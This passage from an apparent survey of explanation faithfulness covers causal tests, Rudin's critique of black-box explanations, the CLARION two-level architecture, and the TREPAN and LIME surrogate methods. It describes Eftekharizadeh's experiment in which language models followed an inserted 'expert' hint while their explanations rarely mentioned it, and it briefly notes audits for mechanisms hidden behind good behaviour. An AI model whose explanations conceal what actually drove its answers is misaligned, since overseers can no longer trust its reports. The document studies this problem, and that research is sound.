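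The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that they contribute independently. It supports tests that delete the words an explanation ranks as most important and check whether the decision changes. If two causes are each sufficient for the decision, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so the test wrongly counts against an explanation that includes them.

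Jacovi and Goldberg set out these assumptions without defending them, and specifically decline to endorse linearity. They observe that researchers mostly use the tests to refute methods by finding counterexamples. Because they expect every method to have counterexamples, they call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures that would show for which tasks or kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

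In July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* that all three assumptions fail for language models that explain themselves. Against the model assumption, they point out that one model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt on different runs. Against the prediction assumption, they cite evidence that spacing, capital letters or a missing comma can change an answer, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. Against the linearity assumption, they note that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, some models still predict whether a review is positive after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion.

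These objections count against the shortcuts more than against the causal definition. Comparing probabilities over many runs, as Matton and colleagues do, deals with the randomness. If a comma changes the answer, the comma is a cause, and an explanation that cites only the meaning of the sentence leaves it out. The reviews are harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an explanation is unfaithful if it credits certain words and the prediction stays the same without them. But the words and the model's background knowledge may each have been enough to produce the prediction, as with the two fatal shots, and in that case the explanation named a real cause.

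Their warning about altered text is a more serious practical problem for the definition. Deleting words can make a sentence so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or responds to the oddness. The experimenter has then changed more than one factor and can't tell from the result what the intended one did.

### Causes that an explanation leaves out

An explanation that omits a factor that changed the decision is unfaithful about that factor. In *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026), Eftekharizadeh argued that such an omission does not prove that whatever produced the explanation lacked access to the cause.

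The argument concerns the computation that produces a language model's answer and the later one that produces its explanation. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions to tell the models that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. The three models in the main analysis then chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. The explaining computation may never have used the information about the expert, or it may have used it, for instance to select which arguments to present, without mentioning it. The transcript would be the same in either case. The shoppers' denials are ambiguous in the same way.

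Mentioning the expert would not show whether the explanation is faithful either. The added sentence is still in the text when the model explains itself, so the model could repeat it without drawing on anything that happened while it was answering.

Researchers therefore have to examine the computation that produces the explanation. Eftekharizadeh distinguishes four findings that are easily confused: information about a cause is *present* in the activations, a measured effect is *attributed* to a few components, altering a component *perturbs* the explanation, and the computation *uses* the information. None of the first three establishes the fourth. In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied internal states from the answering run into the explaining run, and the probabilities of the next word shifted by 0.194 on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice. Copying states from a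 run in which the expert had picked a different option shifted them by 0.189, so nearly all the effect came from inserting states from another run, regardless of their content.

A failed test of this kind supports only the verdict "not established", because the information might travel by an untested route. Herrewijnen and colleagues also claim that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. This claim calls for caution for the same reason, and their evidence that models' explanations are often unfaithful does not show that it is true. But the possibility of an untested route is not evidence that models have such access.

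### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds models that people can read, thinks the search for faithful explanations of networks is misguided. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues as follows about a "black box", a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model, meant to reproduce most of its behaviour.
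2. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box.
3. Nobody would then need the black box, because the explanation could do its job and people could read it.
4. So wherever people need both, the explanation is wrong for some inputs.
5. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader cannot be certain that a given one is right.
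6. People therefore cannot trust the explanation, or the black box either, and for serious decisions they should use a readable model from the start.

The second premise is ambiguous. If "equal" means having the same outputs, an explanation can equal a network and still be a different thing. A network with a million weights might have learned exactly the bank's rule about debt, and the rule would then match the network's decision for every applicant. Rudin would reply that the bank should use the rule instead, and she'd be right, but the rule would still be a perfect explanation. If "equal" means performing the same steps, any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, but it can still be true. For example, "The network refused her because of her district, and would have accepted her from the next one" is true even though it omits the job change and a million weights.

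Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that strict faithfulness is unattainable has a similar gap. They reason that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which means that for some inputs it must fail to match that reasoning. Losing information means that different computations will share an explanation, but the explanation can still be true of each of them. For example, an applicant who owes 51% of her income and one who owes 70% may both correctly be given the explanation "debt above half".

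The argument does apply to explanations meant to hold generally. A rule list that imitates a network makes a prediction for every input, and it is false wherever that prediction differs from the network's output. But a reader can detect these errors more easily than the fifth premise suggests, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the same applicant and compare the outputs. This comparison can't show whether models that agree do so for the same reason.

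Rudin makes that point too, and it is her stronger objection. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the American data both are correlated with race, so a simple model that uses race can imitate the predictions well. Its explanation would be "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", which misstates what the original model computes. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American parole and bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race to the tool's scores, and accused the tool itself of depending on race. Rudin suggests calling such simple models summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

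Incompleteness can also make an explanation useless. Rudin shows two heat maps of a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Each may correctly show which parts of the photograph the network used, but neither explains why it assigned one label rather than the other.

Her recommendation to use readable models holds only if they are accurate enough. She reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She claims most firmly that readable models are accurate enough when the data come in meaningful columns like these. A language model's input is a string of tokens, and nothing comparable to the three rules exists for most of what it does.

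### Explaining decisions by reasons

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli (2022) defends simplified explanations. Zerilli distinguishes completeness, realism (being faithful to how the system computes) and interpretability, and argues that people can often judge whether a decision was justified without the first two. For example, a council that bans tall buildings gives the considerations that mattered to the majority, which residents can dispute, without describing its members' brain activity. Since networks increasingly make decisions that people used to make, Zerilli thinks the same kind of explanation should normally be acceptable from them.

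Zerilli borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The easiest way to predict a chess computer, for instance, is to assume it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli does not claim that networks literally have beliefs. He requires an explanation in these terms to be brief and to predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, researchers found that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. The explanation "It takes snow as a sign of a wolf" leaves out the weights and layers, but it is enough to show that the network's reason is a bad one.

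Zerilli replies to Rudin that imperfect fidelity is not what makes such explanations misleading. He agrees that citing race would be somewhat misleading if a model used only age and criminal history, but thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. This gives prediction too much weight. A defendant who wants to know whether the tool treated him differently because of his race would get the wrong answer from that explanation, even if it predicted almost every score correctly.

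Requiring explanations to predict the effects of deliberate changes to the inputs removes the problem. The explanation based on race predicts that changing a defendant's recorded race, while keeping his age and record the same, would change his score, but the model's score does not change. With this requirement, Zerilli's standard comes close to the causal definition of faithfulness, at least for inputs.

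He also asks that explanations of networks predict decisions no worse than the explanations people give for their own. He admits that people's explanations may rarely allow anyone to predict what they would choose, and the stocking and choice blindness experiments suggest that this could be a low standard. He assumes that the networks he discusses, which learn to classify from labelled examples, are too simple to have deceptive motives, but someone auditing a system for a mechanism hidden behind good behaviour cannot assume that.

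Zerilli himself lists cases that need a deeper account, including malfunctions, where engineers have to find the faulty part, and correlations that nobody understands. For example, a medical model might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia. A doctor who learned only that the model relied on asthma could not judge its advice. She would also need to know that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively, which probably explains their recovery.

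### What a network computes and how it computes it

An explanation in rules may also be right about one aspect of a network and wrong about another. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Marr compared these levels to explanations of flight, where aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how.

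Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, apply this to the old argument between connectionists and their critics. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people must use structured symbols because they combine ideas systematically, so that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". Griffiths and colleagues reply that large networks now do much the same, so this behaviour is no longer good evidence that a mind or machine manipulates symbols internally. They also note that these networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic systems. A symbolic account can therefore correctly describe what a network computes even when the underlying process is subsymbolic.

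On this view, "it applied the rule about debt" contains two claims. The first is that the network's decisions follow the rule, which an experimenter can check by varying debt and income. The second is that the network stores the rule in some readable form and uses it to make decisions, which no experiment on its inputs and outputs can establish. The first claim is enough for someone who wants to predict how the network will treat the next applicant, but someone who wants to edit the rule inside the network needs the second to be true.

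Griffiths and colleagues say that networks approximate symbolic systems without reproducing them perfectly, which limits how far even the first claim can be trusted. They mention that in language models, as in people, knowledge of the world interferes with judgements of logical validity. The explanation "It accepted the conclusion because the premises imply it" may describe a network well on most arguments, but it would be false wherever the network accepted a conclusion because it was believable.

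## Two-level architectures that learn rules from their own behaviour

CLARION, a model of the mind that Ron Sun has developed since the 1990s, combines a neural network with explicit rules, many of them learned from the network's successes. Both the rules and the network can influence what the program does, so a researcher can ask whether a rule helped cause a particular action. The question matters because a rule can match everything a network does without playing any part in producing it.

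CLARION stands for Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line. Most earlier models of skill assumed that people start with facts and instructions and turn them into skill through practice. Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, call this top-down learning and argue that it can't be the only kind. They cite experiments in which people learned to control a simulated system without instructions but couldn't state the rules they used. In another experiment, people's ability to put their knowledge into words improved along with their performance, but lagged behind it. CLARION was designed to learn bottom-up, acquiring skill first and rules afterwards.

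CLARION has separate subsystems for action, for memory and reasoning, for motivation, and for regulating the other three. Each has an implicit lower level and an explicit upper level. The interaction between levels is clearest in the action-centred subsystem, which selects the next action.

### The network that acts

Sun and his colleagues tested this subsystem on a task from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The player must steer a submarine through a minefield to a target before the fuel runs out. Seven sonar gauges show how close the mines are in different directions, and other gauges show the remaining fuel and the distance and direction of the target.

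The lower level is a neural network that takes in the current gauge readings, x, and outputs a number Q(x, a) for each action a, such as turning right. This Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow if the submarine takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less.

The network learns these values by trial and error, through a method called Q-learning. After each action, the program observes the reward r and the new readings y, and computes how far the estimate was off:

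δ = r + γ max_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)

Here max_b Q(y, b) is the value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the value of future rewards. The program then adjusts the network's weights so as to move Q(x, a) by a fraction η of the error:

ΔQ(x, a) = ηδ

Suppose the network values turning right at 0.50. The turn brings no immediate reward, but the best next action has a value of 0.70. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.63 − 0.50 = 0.13, so the value of turning right goes up. Over many attempts, these corrections carry information about reaching the target back to much earlier decisions.

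To choose an action, the program usually takes one with a high value but sometimes tries others:

p(a | x) = exp(Q(x, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(x, b)/T)

The temperature T controls how random the choice is. If the only options are turning right, worth 0.5, and turning left, worth 0.4, the program turns right 73% of the time at T = 0.1 and almost always at T = 0.01.

This procedure doesn't produce reasons, which fits Sun's view that implicit knowledge is hard to report because of its format. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, add that such knowledge is not completely inaccessible, since indirect methods may reach it.

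### Making rules out of successes

The upper level holds rules of the form "if the readings are such-and-such, do a". People can write some of these in by hand, but CLARION's main method, the rule-extraction-refinement algorithm, builds them from what happens when the network acts. After every action, it goes through the following steps:

1. It checks whether the action was successful, meaning that δ was above a chosen threshold. In tasks where the reward comes immediately, it can simply check whether the reward was high enough.
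2. If the action was successful and no existing rule covers it, the program creates a rule. The condition lists the exact value of every reading at that moment, so at first the rule applies only to identical situations.
3. For each rule, and for slightly wider and narrower versions of it, the program counts how often the action succeeded and failed when the condition was met.
4. If the rule is doing well and a wider version would do better, the program widens the condition by allowing one more value of one reading.
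5. If the rule is doing badly and a narrower version would do better, the program removes one value. If that leaves a reading with no permitted values, the rule can never apply, and the program deletes it.

The success criterion in the first step measures how much better the outcome was than the network had estimated. If the estimates were perfect, δ would average zero for good and bad actions alike, so the step works best while the network is still learning.

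To compare two conditions A and B for the same action, the program uses a measure called information gain. With S for the number of successes and F for the number of failures:

IG(A, B) = log₂[(S_A + 1)/(S_A + F_A + 2)] − log₂[(S_B + 1)/(S_B + F_B + 2)]

Each fraction is roughly a success rate. The added 1 and 2 keep small samples from looking too certain, so a rule with one success and no failures gets 2/3 instead of 1. A positive result means the action does better under A than under B.

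As an example with invented numbers, suppose the network turns right when mines are close in front and on the left and the target is straight ahead. The turn succeeds, and the program creates rule C from those readings (the example omits the other gauges for simplicity). Later, the counts for turning right are as follows.

| Condition for turning right | Successes | Failures | Adjusted success rate |
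|---|---|---|---|
| Any readings at all | 39 | 59 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| Rule C: mines close in front and on the left, target ahead | 8 | 2 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| C, but with the target ahead or to the left | 15 | 3 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| C, but with or without a mine close on the left | 11 | 7 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

The program first compares C with turning right regardless of the readings, which gives log₂(0.75/0.40) ≈ 0.91. C passes if the threshold for widening is 0.5. Allowing the target to be on the left gains log₂(0.80/0.75) ≈ 0.09 over C, while ignoring the mine on the left loses 0.32. The program therefore makes the first change and resets the counts.

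Suppose the wider rule now has 3 successes and 9 failures, an adjusted rate of 4/14, or about 0.29. If turning right in general still has a rate of 0.40, the rule's information gain is about −0.49. All 3 successes and 2 of the failures came with the target ahead, where the adjusted rate is 4/7. Removing "target to the left" therefore doubles the rate, a gain of exactly 1, so the program returns to rule C. The earlier counts may have been lucky, or the network's estimates, which the success criterion depends on, may have changed.

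When a wider rule covers narrower ones, the program sets the narrower ones aside and restores them if the wider rule shrinks. Wilson, Lynch and colleagues, in *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, add that the program multiplies the counts by 0.9 after each episode, so that old evidence loses weight. They also show how widening can go wrong when CLARION learns the repeating sequence 1 2 3 2 3 4. It might start with the rule "after 1 2 3 2 3 comes 4" and correctly find that the first number doesn't matter. But if it widens the rule to "after 2 3 comes 4", the rule fails the first time 2 3 appears in the sequence, because the next number is 2.

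The network learns by shifting its values a little after every action, while the program creates, changes or deletes a rule in the upper level all at once. This makes the upper level easy to read, but its rules can use only the conditions that the designers' list of readings and values allows.

### Combining the two levels

When a rule and the network favour different actions, CLARION has two main ways of deciding between them. One is to add up their recommendations. Each action a gets the score

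v(a) = w₁ l(a) + w₂ Q(x, a)

where l(a) is 1 if a rule recommends the action and 0 otherwise. The program then chooses between the scores with the same temperature formula as before. Slusarz and Sun used w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.8 and T = 0.01. With these settings, a rule almost always decides the action if the network values its own favourite by less than 0.25 more, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

For example, if the network values turning left at 0.60 and turning right at 0.50, and a rule recommends right, the scores are 0.48 for left and 0.60 for right. The submarine almost always turns right, but without the rule it would almost always turn left. If the network had valued right at 0.70 and left at 0.50, the submarine would have turned right with or without the rule.

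The other method is to pick one level at random for each action and let it choose the action alone. The probabilities can be fixed or depend on how successful each level has been. If the upper level's rules succeed 40% of the time and the lower level's network 60%, and both levels are weighted equally, the upper level chooses 40% of the actions. Wilson and colleagues also describe a variant in which the upper level checks and corrects the network's answer, which they think probably happens when people reason towards an explicit conclusion. In another variant, the lower level takes the upper level's output into account, which they think is mostly what happens in skilled performance.

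### Comparing CLARION with people

Sun, Merrill and Peterson compared ten people with ten runs of the model in each of several versions of the minefield task. In the standard version, participants made 100 attempts a day for five days, with 60 mines in the field and at most 200 steps per attempt. Some participants also watched replays of their attempts and said what they had been thinking. Others had to listen for words from a given category while steering.

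The researchers represented these conditions by changing how easily the model learned rules. For the talking condition, they lowered the thresholds for rule learning and had the model rehearse past episodes. For the listening condition, they raised the thresholds, assuming that a second task occupies the explicit level.

The second task reduced success for both people and the model, including when they had trained among 30 mines and then moved to a field of 60. Talking about their attempts improved success for both. Their learning curves correlated at between 0.82 and 0.91 in the three conditions compared this way. However, people who had to talk through 15 of their 25 attempts succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 33% for people who talked less. Without one participant who reached 60%, the first group's rate was about 3%. The researchers reproduced this poor performance in the model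 by lowering the thresholds even further.

These results suggest that explaining your actions can change how you learn to act. They are weaker evidence for CLARION's explanation of this effect. The link between talking and the rule thresholds is an assumption, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify the contributions of the two levels directly. With ten people per condition, a test could easily miss a difference between the people and the model. The comparisons concern success rates, so they don't test whether the model's rules resemble what participants said about their replays.

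Slusarz and Sun simulated a different task, in which people had to keep the output of an imaginary sugar factory at a target level by choosing the size of its workforce. In another version, they had to keep a simulated person "very friendly" by choosing how friendly to be themselves. There were 12 levels in each case, and the system followed the equation

P = 2W − P₁ + N

where W was the participant's choice, P₁ the previous output, and N a random change of −1, 0 or +1. An output within one level of the target counted as a success. The table gives the average number of successes in each block of ten trials.

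| Group | Factory: people | Factory: model | Person: people | Person: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Explained their thinking after each block | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Saw 12 correct examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Received a simple rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

The model matches the overall pattern, in which explanation helps somewhat and direct instruction helps more. Slusarz and Sun represented the examples and the simple rule by writing them into the upper level before training. They gave the model extra practice on the second version to account for people's everyday experience with other people.

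The group given the rule shows that people can know a rule without consistently following it. The rule was to choose the level halfway between the current output and the target. The equation then gives an output of the target plus N, which always counts as a success. If the halfway point falls between two levels, rounding it gives a success two-thirds of the time. Anyone who always followed the rule should therefore have averaged at least 6.7 successes out of 10. These participants averaged 4.00 and 5.91, so they must sometimes have done something else, although they could presumably have stated the rule at any point. The model had the same rule written into it and didn't always follow it either.

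In this simulation, the model's other rules came from a series of equations that the researchers had supplied, not from the network. The series included the equation that controlled the factory. The model tested the equations from simple to complex and dropped the ones that did badly. This is a reasonable way to model someone testing hypotheses, but it makes the upper level's success less impressive, because the researchers had already decided what kinds of rule it could find.

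Slusarz and Sun also set out to model an experiment by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, in which people interacted with a simulated person whose friendliness depended either on their latest input or on the one before it. When told to search for the pattern, people did better in the first case and worse in the second. They improved in both cases once the experimenters told them which input mattered. Explicit search apparently helped only when the cause was easy to notice. In *The Interaction of the Explicit and the Implicit in Skill Learning*, Sun, Slusarz and Terry (2005) conclude more broadly that researchers should study implicit and explicit learning together, because each affects what the other contributes.

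### When a rule explains an action

Suppose CLARION turns right and a rule in its upper level recommends turning right in that situation. An observer could cite the rule as the reason for the turn, but whether that explanation is faithful depends on which level chose the action.

Suppose the rule applies on 1,000 occasions, the program picks the upper level at random on 40% of them, and the network on its own would do what the rule recommends 90% of the time.

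| Level that decided | Occasions | Action matched the rule | Network alone would have done the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 400 | 400 | 360 |
| Lower | 600 | 540 | 600 |

The action matches the rule on 940 occasions, so the rule predicts behaviour 94% of the time. But the rule produced the action on only 400 of those occasions. On the other 540, the network produced the action and the rule only describes it. A program that gave the rule as the reason whenever it matched the action would be wrong about the source of the action in 57% of its explanations (540 out of 940), and nobody could discover this by watching the submarine.

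The rule also changed the action on only 40 occasions, because on the other 360 the network would have done the same thing without it. By the simplest definition of a cause, the rule therefore mattered in 4% of cases. But as with the bank that refused Alice, the rule can be the actual cause even when a backup would have led to the same result. The count of 400 is therefore better for explaining how the decisions came about, though 40 is more useful for deciding whether to delete the rule.

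The question is harder to answer when the two levels' recommendations are added together, because both contribute to every score. A researcher can still recalculate the scores without the rule and see whether the most probable action changes. In the earlier example, the rule reversed the choice when the network slightly favoured left, but made almost no difference when the network already favoured right.

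CLARION has an advantage over people like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, because the program can record which level decided each action and include that in its explanation. The explanation could be "I followed a rule" for 400 of the actions and "I acted from practice, and this rule fits what I did" for the other 540.

Even the second of these answers may be misleading about what the network responded to. The program widens a rule when the action keeps succeeding, whether or not the network treats the new situations the same way. Suppose turning right works equally well wherever the target is, so the program drops the target's direction from the rule. The network may still assign turning right a much higher value when the target is ahead. The rule would then be correct about when turning right works but omit something that affected the network's choice. To detect the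 omission, an experimenter would have to change the target's direction and see whether the network's choice changed.

The distinction between causing and describing can also become less clear over time, because the network learns from every action, including those the upper level chose. A rule may make the submarine turn right repeatedly until the network has learned to do so by itself. The rule is then no longer the immediate cause of the turn, but it is part of the reason the network learned to make it.

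### Symbols as descriptions of thought

In CLARION, a rule can choose an action by itself. *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* (Silver and Mitchell, 2023) gives symbols a more limited role. It proposes that thinking consists of distributed neural activity and that symbols are mainly tools for communication. People use them to pass on knowledge that listeners or readers would otherwise have to gain by experience. They also use them internally to describe, justify and guide their own thinking. Symbols also make learning easier by narrowing what a learner has to consider, as when a child who hears the word "dog" applied to several animals looks for what they have in common.

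Silver and Mitchell distinguish between the neural activity that represents a symbol and the activity that represents the concept behind it. Brain recordings from people reading words support the distinction. Researchers could tell a word's length from activity about 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appeared, but could no longer do so by 300 milliseconds. Information about its meaning built up separately. Whether the word named a living thing became detectable at about 150 to 200 milliseconds, and whether it named something graspable at about 200 to 250. The later activity was very similar whether people saw an English word, its Portuguese equivalent or a picture.

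This is good evidence that the brain represents a word's meaning largely independently of the word itself. It doesn't show that the words people use to explain a decision describe the activity that led to it. Silver and Mitchell claim that symbols also justify and guide thought, and each of these uses needs separate evidence.

The CLARION experiments mostly concern how rules guide behaviour. Adding a rule to the upper level improved the model's performance, just as giving people the same rule improved theirs. Silver and Mitchell could accept that result without accepting a separate rule level, because they assume that brains and networks also represent symbols in distributed activity. On their view, a rule could influence behaviour through the activity that represents it, but checking whether it had would require looking inside the network.

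### Language models as the lower level

CLARION's original networks were small, and the model couldn't hold a conversation. Sun has recently proposed replacing these networks with language models, and argues for this by analogy in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024). People develop intuition through repeated experience, without being able to say exactly what they have learned. Language models also learn from an enormous number of examples, and store the result in weights that nobody can read directly. Sun concludes that language models correspond to the implicit part of the mind, and that a complete mind also needs an explicit part.

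He supports this with studies in which language models behave like people. In one test of whether they could predict what someone with a false belief would do, a model was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. But similar scores don't establish that the model and people reach their answers in a similar way. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (2024), Sun also cites a 2023 assessment that GPT-4 could do fast, intuitive thinking but not slow, reflective thinking. GPT-4 is now several generations old.

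Newer models trained to reason do much better at mathematics. Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, replies that intuition can be trained too. An experienced mathematician may see what follows from a hypothesis before working through it, so good performance doesn't prove that a model uses more than intuition. This is fair, but it weakens his own argument. He had inferred from the models' limited ability with symbols that they needed only implicit processes. Weak performance is poor evidence that a model lacks an explicit process if strong performance can't show that it has one. The newer models also write out intermediate steps in words, which at least look like explicit processing by Sun's criterion of readable form.

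In the design Sun proposes, several language models, each trained further for a particular task, take over the lower levels of CLARION's subsystems. The upper levels keep their rules and other explicit knowledge. The two levels communicate in ordinary language, with the upper level sending a prompt and the lower level returning text. He compares this to an inner dialogue.

He illustrates it with an agent asked to fetch a knife in an unfamiliar house. The upper level has no relevant rule, so it prompts a language model, which suggests thinking about the problem first. The reasoning subsystem then prompts its own language model, which suggests trying the kitchen. The agent goes there, narrows the search, and eventually brings the knife. The reward for succeeding trains the language model that chose the actions. CLARION also extracts rules from what that model did and adds them to the upper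 level, partly so that it can explain itself later.

This imagined scenario illustrates how the parts are supposed to work together, but it doesn't test whether they do. The minefield and factory results came from versions of CLARION with small networks and a short list of possible actions. They don't show that the same method would find good rules for a language model, which could respond to a request in countless ways. Deciding which features of a house belong in a rule's condition is also much harder than choosing among a few gauge readings.

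The proposed design could also make the source of an explanation less clear. In the minefield, the upper level worked from gauge readings, actions and their results. In the new version, it also receives the language model's sentences, which may already contain reasons. Sun wants the upper level to verify and explain the lower level's answers using its own explicit knowledge. It could use that knowledge to confirm that the kitchen was a sensible suggestion, since kitchens usually contain knives, but the sentence alone would not show whether the language model had suggested the kitchen for that reason.

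## Rules fitted to a trained network from outside

Most networks have no upper level like CLARION's, whose rules can choose actions as well as describe them. Researchers who want rules for these networks must derive them after training, usually by fitting a second, readable model, called a surrogate, to the network. The surrogate has no effect on the network's decisions, so an explanation taken from it is post hoc.

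Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, gives several reasons for extracting rules, including explaining results to users, making a system's internal states visible, anticipating where it will fail, and discovering regularities in data. A rule that only predicts the network's outputs could help anticipate failures, but it would not make the internal states visible.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

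Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, classified extraction methods partly by how much of the network they examine. Decompositional methods use the weights to translate individual units into rules. Pedagogical methods only run the network on chosen inputs and learn rules from the outputs.

For example, a rule can be read from the weights of a unit with three yes-or-no inputs: a recent job change, an address in a poor district, and a debt above half of income. Each input has a weight of 4, and the unit's constant is −6. The total is −2 if one condition holds, 2 if two hold and 6 if all three do. If the unit switches on whenever the total is above zero, it computes "at least two of these three", which researchers call an m-of-n rule. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, did this systematically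 by matching a unit's weights to templates, each corresponding to a symbolic expression.

But the units in many networks don't switch on and off. With the common function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is the total, this unit outputs 0.88 when two conditions hold and 0.998 when all three do. The rule treats both as "on", although later layers may use the difference. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) argues that extracting rules after training always leaves such a gap, and proposes networks whose formula can be read off exactly. Although nobody can count on it, a network may happen to learn something that the rules can express, so "always" is too strong.

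### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced the best-known early method that relies on queries, TREPAN, in 1995. It produces a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a final classification. The program builds the tree as follows:

1. It runs the network on all the training examples and labels each one with the network's output. The tree therefore learns the network's mistakes along with its successes.
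2. It chooses which unfinished branch to extend next. For each branch n, it computes reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network.
3. It collects at least 1,000 cases for that branch. If too few training examples arrive there, it generates more by drawing a random value for each feature, according to how common the values are in the training data. The generated cases must also fit the answers that lead to the branch. The program then runs the network on them.
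4. It finds the single question that best separates the network's answers, and tries to improve it by adding conditions to make an m-of-n rule.
5. It ends a branch once it is confident that nearly all inputs arriving there get the same answer from the network, and stops altogether when the tree has 15 questions.

The formula in the second step picks the branch where the tree disagrees with the network on the largest share of all inputs. A branch that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that receives 10% of inputs and agrees on 55% of them scores 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045, so the program extends it first.

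In the fourth step, the program compares questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the network's answer. If the network refuses 400 of 1,000 applicants, the uncertainty is 0.97 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Suppose a question divides the applicants into two groups of 500, with 350 refusals in one and 50 in the other. The average uncertainty within the groups is then 0.68 bits, a gain of about 0.3. The program divides this gain by a measure of how finely the question splits the cases, which is 1 for two equal groups. This keeps the program from favouring questions just because they have many possible answers.

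Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of 40 units. The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the data. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows how often the network and the TREPAN tree would agree if their mistakes were unrelated.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Agreement if mistakes were unrelated |
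|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 71.9% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 84.4% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and usually much smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. The fidelity figures are harder to interpret, because two accurate models often give the same correct answer. On heart disease, the tree clearly reproduced many of the network's mistakes. On promoters, it agreed with the network only about five percentage points more often than an unrelated model of the same accuracy would have.

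### Explaining one decision at a time

Fifteen questions may be far too few to describe a large network's behaviour on every input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore fit a separate surrogate to each decision. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting random words from a text. It runs the network on the copies and looks for a simple model that predicts the results, giving most weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation ξ(x) is the model g, from a family G of readable models, that minimises

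L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the network's output for an altered copy z, and z′ lists which words are still present. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D from the original x grows, at a rate set by σ. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In the usual version, g sums a weight for each word and can use at most K words.

For example, a network might give the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "not" alone 0.4, "bad" alone 0.1 and the empty text 0.5. If the original has weight 1, each one-word copy 0.5 and the empty copy 0.25, the best-fitting linear model is about 0.14, plus 0.43 if "not" is present and 0.13 if "bad" is present. In LIME's explanation, "bad" would therefore make this review more positive. That is correct for this review, since deleting "bad" lowers the probability, but it would be wrong for most other reviews.

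LIME can expose a serious fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

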